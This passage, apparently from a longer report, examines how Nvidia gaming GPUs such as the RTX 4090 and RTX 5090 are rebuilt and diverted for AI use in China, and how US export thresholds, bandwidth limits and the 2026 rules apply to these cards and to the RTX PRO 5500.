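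MSI, a board partner, does track serial numbers. After a widely shared Reddit post about pallets of its RTX 5090s, the company said that it ships only the Chinese versions of the card to China, and that ordinary RTX 5090s there come mainly from overseas shops through unauthorized resellers (HotHardware, *MSI Denies Involvement In Smuggling Pallets Of GeForce RTX 5090 GPUs*). MSI has an obvious interest in this account, but it fits what Gamers Nexus found. If it is right, even a record of retail sales by country would list many of these cards under the country where they were sold instead of China, and as gaming cards instead of AI hardware.

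Trade and procurement records give much smaller numbers. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. At an average of about $30,000 each, most were probably data-center accelerators. C4ADS also traced 50 shipments of restricted GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

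C4ADS doesn't say how much of this was gaming hardware. If all of it had been RTX 4090s at $2,700 each, roughly their price in China in November 2023, the shipments would have held about 5,000 cards, slightly more than one factory claimed to process in a month. Either the trade is smaller than the workshops suggest or public records miss most of it. The second seems more likely, and C4ADS says its totals almost certainly understate the flow because it counted only chips that the documents name.

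On October 23, 2026, the Hong Kong hardware site HKEPC posted videos of a workshop rebuilding RTX 5090s. Dozens of cards lay on the benches, including models from Asus, Gigabyte, PNY and Nvidia, according to Spider's Web. Workers moved the GPUs and memory to server boards, fitted two-slot blowers, then tested the cards and packed them for delivery. Tom's Hardware estimated from the footage that workshops were converting thousands of cards a day, according to a summary in Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026).

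That rate would be hard to sustain. Custom RTX 5090s then started at $8,500 in the United States. At that price, even 2,000 cards a day would cost the workshops $17 million a day, or about half a billion dollars a month. American shops had almost none left, and Nvidia had reportedly stopped making the card. Kicevski (2026) is more cautious, writing in *RTX 5090 Cards Are Being Rebuilt for AI Server Racks* that the footage suggests a large operation but doesn't establish how many cards it handles or how much it contributes to the shortage.

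An earlier set of photographs, also from HKEPC, is even less reliable. In September 2026, GamesRadar+'s *The GeForce RTX 5090 isn't a "gaming GPU"* treated these photographs of RTX 5090s on pallets as proof that AI companies were buying the card in bulk. Three days later, Amir (2026), in *RTX 5090s are going for as much as $9000*, reported that they might be AI-generated. Unless someone authenticates them, they are not useful evidence of the scale of buying. The doubt about them is also a reason to want a second source for HKEPC's October videos.

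### Gaming cards that nobody rebuilt

Even a complete count of rebuilt cards would miss many gaming cards that run AI. Rebuilding saves space and helps with cooling, but an ordinary RTX 4090 or 5090 runs the same models.

Nguyencongpc, a shop in Vietnam, built an AI machine for a customer from seven unmodified Gigabyte RTX 5090s. Tom's Hardware's *Seven RTX 5090 GPUs power AI server worth over $30,000* compares it to the mining rigs of the pandemic years. The cards sit in an open metal frame, where thickness and airflow matter much less, and cables connect them to the motherboard. Together they draw over 4,000 watts and have 224 gigabytes of memory. Each card has its own 32 gigabytes, so software has to divide a large model among them.

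Those seven cards would be indistinguishable in the supply chain from seven in gamers' PCs. They kept their original boards, coolers, serial numbers and packaging, and the buyer could take the machine apart and sell them to gamers. It is unclear whether cards modified by workshops account for a small part of the AI use of gaming cards in China or most of it, because nobody has published figures for unmodified cards.

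In September 2026, GamesRadar+ put the RTX 5090 at just over $5,000 and the RTX PRO 6000, a GB202 card with 96 gigabytes of memory, at $16,000. Three RTX 5090s then cost about $15,000, had the same total memory as one RTX PRO 6000 and could do much more arithmetic. At the October price of $8,500 each, three cost $25,500. A buyer who mainly needed memory would then have done better with the RTX PRO 6000, if one was available.

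### Nvidia's license and its stance on blowers

Nvidia has tried to keep gaming cards out of data centers through a license clause and pressure on its partners. The license for its gaming driver has prohibited use in data centers since 2017, as Amir points out. A GPU needs the driver to do useful work, so the clause applies even to cards Nvidia has already sold. But someone has to enforce the clause as a contract term, because it doesn't stop the driver from working when a card is put in a server.

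The clause seems to have had little effect in China. AutoDL offered modified gaming cards to the public, and the Urumqi tender openly named the RTX 4090. The clause probably affects large cloud companies, which have lawyers and depend on Nvidia for future accelerators, more than companies that buy rebuilt cards from a workshop in Shenzhen and have much less to lose.

Nvidia also reportedly discouraged its partners from selling blower versions of the RTX 3090. In *RTX 5090 blower GPU sells for $5,999 at U.S. retailer*, Tom's Hardware found no RTX 5090 blower announced by an official partner and suspected that the policy still held. Even so, Manli, MSI and AFOX all had blower versions of the RTX 4090, though few were on sale. AFOX, which doesn't appear to be an official partner, later sold a two-slot RTX 5090 blower for $5,999, three times the original price of an ordinary RTX 5090. It runs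 at the same speed as Nvidia's own RTX 5090, and its power connector is at the rear, as on professional cards.

The shortage of factory-made blower cards raised the cost of putting gaming cards in servers, which presumably protected some sales of cards like the L40S. It also created demand for the workshops' rebuilt cards. If Nvidia's partners had sold plenty of two-slot RTX 4090s, the workshops would have had little reason to rebuild any except to add memory. Nvidia could also have used sales of blower cards to estimate roughly how many gaming dies were going into servers.

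### What the cards can do

According to AI Business's summary, the Financial Times report raised two technical doubts about the rebuilt cards. Gaming chips are weaker at the high-precision calculations that large language models use, and slow connections between the chips limit their value in clusters.

Nvidia halves the rate at which its gaming cards do a common kind of training arithmetic, FP16 with 32-bit sums. An RTX 4090 therefore has only 17% of an H100's peak rate in that format, compared with 33% in FP8. Running a model requires less precision than training one. *Silicon Showdown*, a May 2026 study of consumer hardware, found that NVFP4, a 4-bit format that the RTX 5090 supports, raised the card's throughput by a factor of 1.6 over a standard 16-bit format. Shorter numbers also save memory, which is often the tighter limit. Even at 4 bits per parameter, a model with 80 billion parameters,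 the largest size in the study, takes up 40 gigabytes, too much for a 32-gigabyte RTX 5090.

The second doubt is more serious. Like the AD102 cards, the RTX 5090 lacks NVLink, so it exchanges data with other GPUs over PCIe. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the H100's NVLink at 28 times the speed of PCIe and advises never using PCIe between GPUs when NVLink is available. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because it counts PCIe 4.0 in one direction and NVLink in both. Counting both directions for each, the H100's NVLink is still about 14 times as fast as the RTX 4090's PCIe 4.0 link and 7 times as fast as the RTX 5090's PCIe 5.0 link.

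*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) shows the effect on a pair of cards. The table gives output in tokens per second for small 4-bit models.

| Test | One RTX 5090 | Two RTX 5090s | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 8,000-token documents | 411 | 530 | +29% |
| Qwen3-8B, 16,000-token documents | 232 | 303 | +31% |
| Gemma 12B, 8,000-token documents | 346 | 393 | +14% |
| Qwen3-8B, 64 requests at once | 4,678 | 4,466 | −5% |

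Adding a second card never came close to doubling the output, and in the last test it slightly reduced it. But these models fit easily on one card, so an operator with many users could run a separate copy on each card and divide the requests between them. The copies wouldn't need to communicate, so two cards should produce about 9,400 tokens a second under the conditions of the last test.

A model too large for one card has to be split across several, and the amount of traffic between them depends on how it is split. Tensor parallelism divides every layer among the cards, which must combine their results repeatedly as they process each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls this method extremely slow without NVLink. Pipeline parallelism gives each card a block of whole layers, so a card passes only its final result to the next one.

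If a model represents each token with 8,192 two-byte numbers and an operator splits its layers across eight cards, an arrangement called pipelining, each new token requires seven transfers of 16 kilobytes. At 32 gigabytes a second, the one-way speed of PCIe 4.0, these take about 4 microseconds in total, plus a small fixed delay for each. Training a 7-billion-parameter model, by contrast, produces 14 gigabytes of gradients at every step. With pipelining, a single user's token occupies only one card at a time, but a server with many users can keep all eight busy.

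So the interconnect objection is much weaker for inference than for training. It has also weakened for training since 2023, at least for small models and fine-tuning, because researchers have found ways to work around slow connections and small memories.

*Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (2026) used pipelining on a server with eight RTX 4090s. The tests covered full training of four models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and LoRA fine-tuning of Qwen3-235B, which has 235 billion. Neither the 32-billion-parameter model nor Qwen3-235B fits in the cards' combined 192 gigabytes. A common training setup needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and running averages, or 512 gigabytes for the smaller of the two. The server had 800 gigabytes of ordinary memory for data that didn't fit on the GPUs.

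*MegaTrain* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on a single RTX 3090 with 24 gigabytes of memory. It ran at 30 trillion operations a second, about twice the speed of an established method that also uses the computer's main memory. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so that speed is about 360 tokens a second. At that rate, fine-tuning on 10 million tokens would take about eight hours, and training the same model from scratch on 280 billion tokens, a modest amount by current standards, would take about 25 years.

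Training from scratch therefore needs many cards working together. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes an attempt to train a low-cost counterpart to Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B on servers with eight RTX 5090s each. The budget, according to the paper's title, was under $5,090. Cards do no useful work while waiting for each other's results, so the team adjusted its servers to raise the transfer speed between cards from 32 to 111 gigabytes a second, close to the PCIe limit of 128.

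A 2-billion-parameter model is much smaller than the leading ones, and these experiments give no evidence that thousands of gaming cards could train a frontier model efficiently. Inference scales more easily. The hub planned in Urumqi could run its 12,000 RTX 4090s as 1,500 separate eight-card servers without fast links between them. At 4 bits per parameter, Qwen3-235B takes up about 118 gigabytes, so each server could hold a complete copy and serve its own users.

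## US export rules for gaming cards since 2022

When Nvidia launched the RTX 4090, the United States did not restrict its export to China. By June 2025, the date of the Urumqi tender for 12,000 of the cards, a restriction had been in place for a year and a half.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first broad controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022, five days before the RTX 4090 went on sale. The rule added an entry, 3A090, to the US list of goods that need a license for export to certain countries. The entry covered only chips that scored at least 4,800 when their peak rate in trillions of operations a second was multiplied by the bit length, and that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The RTX 4090 scores 5,285, but its PCIe connection carries only 64 gigabytes a second, so Nvidia could sell it in China without a license.

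The second condition also left a gap for data-center chips. The A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a connection speed of 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia reduced the connection speed to 400 gigabytes a second, kept the arithmetic performance the same, and sold the modified chip in China as the A800.

### The October 2023 thresholds

A second rule took effect on November 17, 2023. It dropped the connection speed test, as The National Law Review explained, and added a limit on performance density, the TPP per square millimeter of die. One commenter had complained to BIS that only a small group of specialists could understand the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed but rewrote 3A090 to simplify the calculations.

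The entry now has two tiers, and a chip can enter each in two ways:

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

BIS wanted to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. A die of 811 square millimeters, about the size of the H100's, with a TPP of exactly 4,800 would have a density of 5.92. If the designer split it into three dies of 270 square millimeters, each would have a TPP of only 1,600 but the same density, so all three would still be in the upper tier. To avoid that tier, the designer would have to spread a low TPP over a large die, which wastes expensive silicon. Adding cheap silicon with older, planar transistors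 to the package doesn't help, because the rule counts only the area made with modern, non-planar ones.

These limits would have covered many gaming cards. The RTX 4070 Ti Super, for example, has a TPP of 2,824 and a density of about 7.5, which would put it in the upper tier. But a note to 3A090 excludes any chip that is not "designed or marketed" for data centers and has a TPP below 4,800, whatever its density. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes this as an exemption for consumer applications.

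A gaming card with a TPP of 4,800 or more is in the upper tier, but its exporter may be able to use an exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). The exporter notifies BIS of a planned sale to China, and BIS has 25 days to decide whether to require a license. Data-center chips are eligible for the exception only if they are in the lower tier. In April 2024 BIS added a companion exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), according to Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip Corrections Rule Updates Controls, Offers Guidance* (2024). ACA requires no notice and is for less sensitive destinations.

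In the 2023 rule, BIS also extended the license requirement, which had applied to China and Macau, to most countries in three groups, because chips sent there might be diverted to China. The first two groups raise concerns about national security and missile technology, and the third, D:5, is under a US arms embargo and includes China. BIS normally denies applications for Macau and D:5 countries and approves those for the other countries, unless the buyer's parent company has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country.

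Exporters also have to write the 3A090 tier, or the code of a related entry for finished products, on the commercial invoice. In principle, these documents could be used to count controlled gaming cards as they leave for China, but not cards just below the threshold.

### One die on both sides of the line

TPP and marketing vary by product, so 3A090 treats the products made from AD102 very differently from one another. The densities below use the die's full area of 608.5 square millimeters.

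| Product | Sold for | SMs on, of 144 | TPP | Density | Position for export to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 128 | 5,285 | 8.69 | Upper tier, NAC possible |
| RTX 4090 D | Gaming | 114 | 4,707 | 7.74 | Outside 3A090 |
| L40S | Data centers | 142 | 5,864 | 9.64 | Upper tier, license needed |
| L40 | Data centers | 142 | 2,896 | 4.76 | Lower tier, NAC possible |
| L20 | Data centers | 92 | 1,912 | 3.14 | Outside 3A090 |

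Nvidia launched the RTX 4090 D about six weeks after the rule took effect. The card runs at the same 2.52 GHz as the RTX 4090 but has 14 fewer SMs. With four tensor cores per SM and 512 FP8 operations per core per cycle, its peak rate is:

114 × 4 × 512 × 2.52 billion = 588 trillion operations a second

Multiplying by 8 bits gives a TPP of 4,707. A card with 116 SMs would have reached 4,790, still just legal, so Nvidia left only a small margin.

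The RTX 4090 D is outside 3A090 only because Nvidia designs and markets it for gamers rather than for data centers. If it were a data-center product, its performance density of 7.74 would put it in the upper tier, and it would not be eligible for License Exception NAC.

Nvidia does market the L20 for data centers, so the density limits apply to it. To stay out of both tiers, a data-center product with a TPP of 1,600 or more must have a density below 3.2 and a TPP below 2,400. On AD102 the density limit is the stricter of the two:

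3.2 × 608.5 = 1,947

The L20's TPP of 1,912 is 2% below that ceiling because the card has both fewer active SMs and a halved tensor rate. Its listed FP8 rate is 239 trillion operations a second, half of what its tensor cores could do. At the full rate, its 92 SMs running at about 2.5 GHz would have a TPP of around 3,800 and a density above 6, which would put the card in the upper tier. Nvidia had also halved the rate on the L40, before the density rule existed.

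Of the two unrestricted cards, the RTX 4090 D gaming card has 2.5 times the TPP of the L20 AI accelerator. The L20's main advantage is its 48 gigabytes of memory, twice as much as the RTX 4090 D has, but Chinese workshops can double the RTX 4090 D's memory. A buyer willing to use a rebuilt card can therefore get the L20's memory capacity with much more computing power, without anyone exporting a chip listed in 3A090.

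### What "designed or marketed" means

BIS has left a lot of room for argument about what it means for a product to be designed or marketed for a data center. The US law firm Akin Gump notes in *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule for October 17 Advanced Semiconductor and Semiconductor Manufacturing* that the 166-page corrections rule of April 2024 didn't clarify this.

Some cards are easy to classify as data-center or gaming products. Nvidia sells the L20 with a fanless cooler for servers and the RTX 4090 D with fans. The license for Nvidia's gaming driver also bans data-center use, which supports the company's position that it doesn't market the RTX 4090 D for data centers.

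A card like AFOX's RTX 5090 blower, which has a gaming GPU but suits a server, is harder to classify. The RTX 5090's TPP is above 4,800, so any version is in the upper tier. But if BIS considered the blower version to be designed for data centers, its seller couldn't use NAC. The same judgment would matter more for a blower version of the RTX 4090 D, because it would move the card from outside 3A090 into the upper tier.

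A card's status also depends on whose marketing counts. When a workshop in Shenzhen puts an RTX 4090 D on a server board and sells it to a data center, the finished product is plainly designed for data-center use. But Nvidia and its board partner sold the card for gaming, and it had already been exported before the workshop changed it.

Regulators could instead classify products by physical features, such as memory capacity or a fast connection to other GPUs. Designers can change those too, and the 2022 rule had shown how quickly Nvidia could bring a connection below a published limit. The 2023 rule combines the two approaches. The status of weaker cards depends on which market the seller says they are for, but a card with a total processing performance above 4,800 falls under 3A090 regardless of its stated market.

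### GB202 and the 2025 limits on bandwidth

Nvidia had to make the same adjustments for GB202, the 750-square-millimeter die in the RTX 5090 and in workstation cards such as the RTX PRO 5500. Its shortest number format is the 4-bit FP4, and the TPP calculation has to start from the FP4 rate. Nvidia advertises 3,352 trillion FP4 operations a second for the RTX 5090 with sparsity. The rate without sparsity is half that, 1,676 trillion, and multiplying 1,676 by 4 bits gives a TPP of 6,704.

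| | RTX 5090 | RTX 5090 D | RTX 5090 D V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | January 2025 | January 2025 | August 2025 |
| SMs on | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| Dense FP4 rate (trillion/s) | 1,676 | 1,187.5 | 1,187.5 |
| TPP | 6,704 | 4,750 | 4,750 |
| Density | 8.9 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Memory | 32 GB | 32 GB | 24 GB |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,792 | 1,792 | 1,344 |

The RTX 5090 D, made for China, has as many SMs as the standard RTX 5090. Nvidia cut its tensor-core throughput by 29% to meet the export limit, which reduces gaming performance less than disabling SMs would. An inspector couldn't tell the two cards apart by counting working SMs, although only the standard card falls under 3A090.

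Memory bandwidth became a problem for such cards in April 2025. Nvidia was then selling China the H20, an HBM accelerator with a TPP of only 2,368. The H20 was outside 3A090, but its memory could deliver about 4,000 gigabytes a second, slightly more than each GPU of an H100 NVL. That made it good at running language models. On April 9 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export to China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two.

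BIS can impose a requirement like this by writing to a company, and it doesn't publish the letters. The exact numbers therefore come from the press. The Financial Times reported that month that Intel had told its Chinese customers about three limits, and that a chip needed a license if it reached any one of them:

- memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes a second
- input and output bandwidth of 1,100 gigabytes a second
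- a total of 1,700 gigabytes a second for the two together

Only the first limit, on memory bandwidth, is likely to matter for a gaming card. An RTX 5090's PCIe 5.0 connection carries 128 gigabytes a second in both directions combined, far below the limit of 1,100. A card with the same connection and memory bandwidth just under the limit would have a total bandwidth of about 1,530 gigabytes a second, which is also allowed.

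The RTX 5090 D exceeds the memory limit by 28%. In the V2, Nvidia cut the width of the memory connection from 512 bits to 384 and left the memory chips at 28 gigabits a second per pin:

384 × 28 ÷ 8 = 1,344 gigabytes a second

One more 32-bit memory controller would have brought the memory bandwidth to 1,456 gigabytes a second. It isn't public whether the letters covered gaming cards, but the V2's design makes most sense if Nvidia believed that they covered them or soon would. The change also removed 8 gigabytes of memory, so the V2 can hold only smaller models. When running a model with 20 gigabytes of weights, it can generate at most 67 tokens a second for one user, compared with 90 on the original.

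The RTX PRO 6000D, a server card for China that also uses GB202, came even closer to the bandwidth limit, at 1,398 gigabytes a second, Reuters reported in August 2025. Because it is a data-center product, the density rule applies to it. On a 750-square-millimeter die, the density limit of 3.2 corresponds to a TPP of 2,400, the same as the other limit. To stay outside 3A090, the RTX PRO 6000D would therefore need a TPP below 2,400, about half that of the RTX 5090 D, which was sold to gamers.

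In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the card, adding to the obstacles posed by US law.

### The rules in December 2026

BIS changed how it reviews license applications in January 2026 and changed the scope of the license requirement in November. It announced no change to the TPP and density thresholds in its summaries of the two rules.

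The January change applies to chips that already need a license. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review license applications for China and Macau case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. These applications previously faced a presumption of denial. The rule gives the H200 as an example. The RTX 4090 and 5090 are far below both limits.

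The conditions suit accelerators much better than gaming cards. The exporter must show that the United States has enough of the product and that the sale won't delay any American order. Shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half of those to US customers. The final recipient has to screen its users and secure its site, and an independent laboratory in the United States has to test a sample before export. The more lenient policy covers only exports from the United States, so cards going directly from an Asian factory to China still face a presumption of denial.

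An H200 for a named Chinese data center may have a better chance of a license than an RTX 5090 for a gamer, even though the H200 has more than twice the total processing performance (TPP). A shop selling RTX 5090s to individual gamers couldn't easily promise to screen the cards' users. Nvidia would also have struggled to show that US supply was sufficient in the autumn of 2026, when American shops had almost sold out of the cards.

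The November rule is mainly about companies that rent chips instead of buying them. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. So a Chinese company that couldn't import certain chips could still use them in a foreign data center.

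The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that route. Since November 19, 2026, an exporter has needed a license if it knows its chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another D:5 country. Data centers that already provided such computing power have 90 days to get a license. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

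*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold for "significant" as a combined TPP of more than 12,000,000. Separate sites count together if their operator runs them as one system. The control covers chips in 3A090 (except HBM sold separately) and computers and other products containing those chips.

BIS's introduction to the rule doesn't mention gaming cards, but the categories include the fastest ones. A data center would pass the threshold with the following numbers of cards:

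| Chip | TPP | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 1,790 |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 2,271 |
| RTX 4090 D or RTX 5090 D | 4,707 or 4,750 | Not in 3A090 |

If a company built the Urumqi hub abroad and rented it to Chinese customers, its 12,000 RTX 4090s alone would have a combined TPP of 63 million, over five times the threshold. The same number of RTX 4090 Ds would have 56 million, but the control wouldn't cover them as long as they counted as gaming cards. The rule therefore gives such operators a reason to prefer cards with a TPP just below 4,800, at least for inference.

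The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. An RTX 5090 for a shop in Singapore is formally in the same tier as an H100. NAC and ACA presumably still apply, because they predate the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing plan of January 2025 that BIS never enforced and has now formally withdrawn. Whether the Singapore shop can get its cards without a license depends on whether ACA extends to the five new countries.

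A week after the rule took effect, Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping servers containing its chips to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), which cited the Financial Times. The report was about servers, not gaming cards. It was unclear whether the halt would be temporary.

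Exporters also need a license to supply companies anywhere in the world whose parent has its headquarters in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first imposed this requirement in November 2023 and reminded exporters of it in guidance dated May 31, 2026 (BIS, 2026). A distributor can check who owns a corporate customer, but this is much harder for a shop that sells single cards over the counter.

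### A declaration at the shop

In October 2026, Morales reported in *Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge* that the American electronics chain was asking RTX 5090 buyers for photo identification and a signed declaration. Buyers have to disclose where the card will be installed and promise to keep it in the United States.

A sale within the United States is not normally an export, but a seller can be liable if it knows that a customer intends to export a controlled product illegally. A customer's signed promise not to do so helps the seller show that it didn't know. It also makes it harder for a buyer who ships cards abroad to claim not to have known the rules.

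For someone counting AI chips, these forms would be a rare record of where gaming cards go after a retail sale. They would be most useful for spotting bulk buyers who return under the same name, and less useful for spotting a group of people who each buy one card. They also depend on buyers giving the true address. Buyers state where a card will be but not how it will be used, so someone who runs AI models on seven RTX 5090s in an American garage can sign the form honestly.

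A declaration linked to a card's serial number could help investigators identify who bought it, but it would do little against buyers who ship only the GPU without the rest of the card, like the one Gamers Nexus spoke to.

### Whether to control gaming cards at all

When the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, Nvidia complained that it would restrict technology already common in gaming PCs. The rule was later withdrawn, but the complaint still partly applies because the RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, remains in the same tier of 3A090 as the newest accelerators.

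The January 2026 policy strengthens Nvidia's case. It is hard to argue that an RTX 4090 is too powerful for China when the United States will consider exporting the H200, which has three times its TPP and more than four times its memory bandwidth. The threshold also does little to restrict AD102, because the unrestricted RTX 4090 D has 89% of the RTX 4090's TPP. Eight RTX 4090 Ds offer slightly more computing power than seven RTX 4090s. Because the threshold is fixed at 4,800, more gaming cards will cross it as chips improve, whether or not they become more important for AI.

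One argument for keeping the controls is that Chinese workshops have rebuilt thousands of gaming cards for AI buyers. BIS added the density limit on the grounds that many small chips can replace one large one, and that reasoning also applies to gaming cards, at least for running models. H200 licenses also name the recipient, limit the volume and require the product to be tested. Gaming card sales have no such conditions, so it isn't necessarily inconsistent to allow the more powerful H200 under license while restricting gaming cards.

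The ceiling also limits how far sellers can get around the other rules by calling a product a gaming card, since the card's TPP must still be below 4,800. Without it, a designer could put a full AD102 or GB202 on a card with a gaming name and sell it in China in any quantity, and workshops could then convert the cards for data-center use. Chinese gamers lose little under the ceiling, because the RTX 4090 D has only 11% fewer SMs than the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090 D has as many as the RTX 5090.

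On balance, the argument for having a ceiling is stronger than the argument for setting it at 4,800 TPP. That limit cuts the RTX 4090's TPP by 11% and the RTX 5090's by 29%, and it would cut a faster die's by more. Limiting memory may be a better way to restrict cards meant for inference, as the RTX 5090 D V2's smaller and slower memory suggests, but workshops can add memory chips after the sale, though they can't easily restore a memory controller or an SM that Nvidia has disabled in the silicon.

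## GB202, a die moved from the RTX 5090 to the RTX PRO 5500

In September 2026 Nvidia listed a new workstation card, the RTX PRO 5500, on its website, apparently without a press release. By October 20, Chinese customers had ordered more than six million of them, and RTX 5090s had almost disappeared from American shops. Both cards use the GB202 die with the same number of SMs enabled. Leakers and some of the trade press concluded that Nvidia was moving dies from the gaming card to the workstation card. Nvidia denies that it has discontinued the RTX 5090 but hasn't said how it divides the dies between the two cards.

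Moving GB202 dies from the RTX 5090 to the RTX PRO 5500 requires no change at the foundry. TSMC would use the same masks, ship the same wafers, and count the same number of GB202 dies, but many of those dies would go to AI companies instead of shops.

### GB202 and its products

GB202 belongs to Blackwell, Nvidia's GPU generation after Ada Lovelace. It is 23% larger than AD102 and has 192 SMs. Sellers usually advertise the number of CUDA cores, the ordinary arithmetic units, instead of SMs. The datasheet *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Workstation Edition*, from the board partner PNY, lists 24,064 CUDA cores. Each SM has 128, so that card has 188 SMs.

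TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration* gives the SM counts of five products:

| Product | Sold for | SMs on, of 192 | Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 6000 | Workstations and servers | 188 | 96 GB | 1,792 |
| RTX 5090 | Gaming | 170 | 32 GB | 1,792 |
| RTX PRO 5500 | Workstations | 170 | 84 GB | 1,398 |
| RTX PRO 6000D | Servers in China | 156 | 84 GB | 1,398 |
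| RTX PRO 5000 | Workstations | 110 | 48 or 72 GB | 1,344 |

The two Chinese versions of the RTX 5090, the D and the D V2, also have 170 SMs.

A die with 180 working SMs can go into any of these cards except the RTX PRO 6000. TechRadar describes the RTX PRO 5500 as the first professional card to use exactly the dies that previously went mainly into the RTX 5090.

The RTX 5090 needs all 512 bits of the GB202 die's memory interface, while the RTX PRO 5500 needs at most 448. A die with a fault in part of that interface can therefore go into the workstation card but not the standard gaming card. Some RTX PRO 5500s may contain dies that could not have been used in a standard RTX 5090.

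### The two cards with 170 SMs

| | RTX 5090 | RTX PRO 5500 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | January 2025 | September 2026 |
| Price | $1,999 at launch | About $11,400 in Chinese bulk orders; $17,999 at a US reseller |
| Tensor cores | 680 | 680 |
| Cache on | 96 MB | 96 MB |
| Memory | 32 GB | 84 GB, with error correction |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,792 | 1,398 |
| Power limit | 575 W | 600 W |

The width of the RTX PRO 5500's memory connection is uncertain. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7*, noted that PNY listed it as 416 bits, which is hard to reconcile with the card's 84 gigabytes of memory. With a chip on each side of the board for every 32 bits, a 416-bit connection has room for 26 chips, which would hold only 78 gigabytes at 3 gigabytes each. Nvidia could reach 84 with 20 chips of 3 gigabytes and six of 4, but Lilly also suggested that PNY had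 made a typo and that the real figure was 448 bits. TechRadar gives 28 chips of 3 gigabytes, which fits 448 bits.

For someone running AI models, the extra memory usually matters more than the lost bandwidth. One RTX PRO 5500 can hold a 40-gigabyte model, which is too large for an RTX 5090, and generate up to 35 tokens a second for a single user. A 20-gigabyte model fits on both cards and runs faster on the RTX 5090, at up to 90 tokens a second compared with 70 on the RTX PRO 5500.

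The difference in cost grows with model size. At 4 bits per parameter, Qwen3-235B needs four RTX 5090s or two RTX PRO 5500s. Four RTX 5090s would have cost about $8,000 at the launch price and $34,000 at the October 2026 price of $8,500 each. Two RTX PRO 5500s cost $22,800 at the Chinese bulk price.

An operator can also split the RTX PRO 5500 into two isolated parts with 42 gigabytes of memory each. Each part has its own memory, cache and compute cores, according to *84GB GDDR7！英伟达RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell专业显卡登场* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's product page by the Chinese news portal 中华网. This suits companies that rent out computing power, because two customers can share a card without slowing each other down.

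The extra memory explains only part of the price. The workstation card costs 5.7 times the RTX 5090's launch price at its Chinese price of $11,400, and nine times at the $17,999 listed by the reseller SHI Government Solutions. If the additional 52 gigabytes accounted for the whole difference at the Chinese price, each would cost $181. Buyers of the RTX 4060 Ti paid $12.50 for each extra gigabyte in 2023. Memory was much more expensive in 2026, but TechRadar judged that it still didn't come close to explaining the gap.

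TechRadar concluded that Nvidia makes far more profit per die from the workstation card. This is probably true, though the launch price exaggerates the difference. The Chinese bulk price is only a third higher than the $8,500 that American shops were charging for an RTX 5090. How much Nvidia gives up by making fewer gaming cards depends on how much of that $8,500 goes to Nvidia rather than to board partners, distributors and shops.

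### Why the card can go to China

The press generally treats the RTX PRO 5500 as legal to export. On October 20, Reuters called it export-compliant in a story that BNN Bloomberg ran as *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Tom's Hardware described it as "fully compliant" the same day in *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500*.

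The memory bandwidth is the best evidence in the specifications. At 1,398 gigabytes a second, it is just below the reported US limit of 1,400 and identical to that of the RTX PRO 6000D. Nvidia had to slow the memory to get below the limit. At the RTX 5090's 28 gigabits a second per pin, a 448-bit connection would provide 1,568 gigabytes a second, and even a 416-bit one would provide 1,456.

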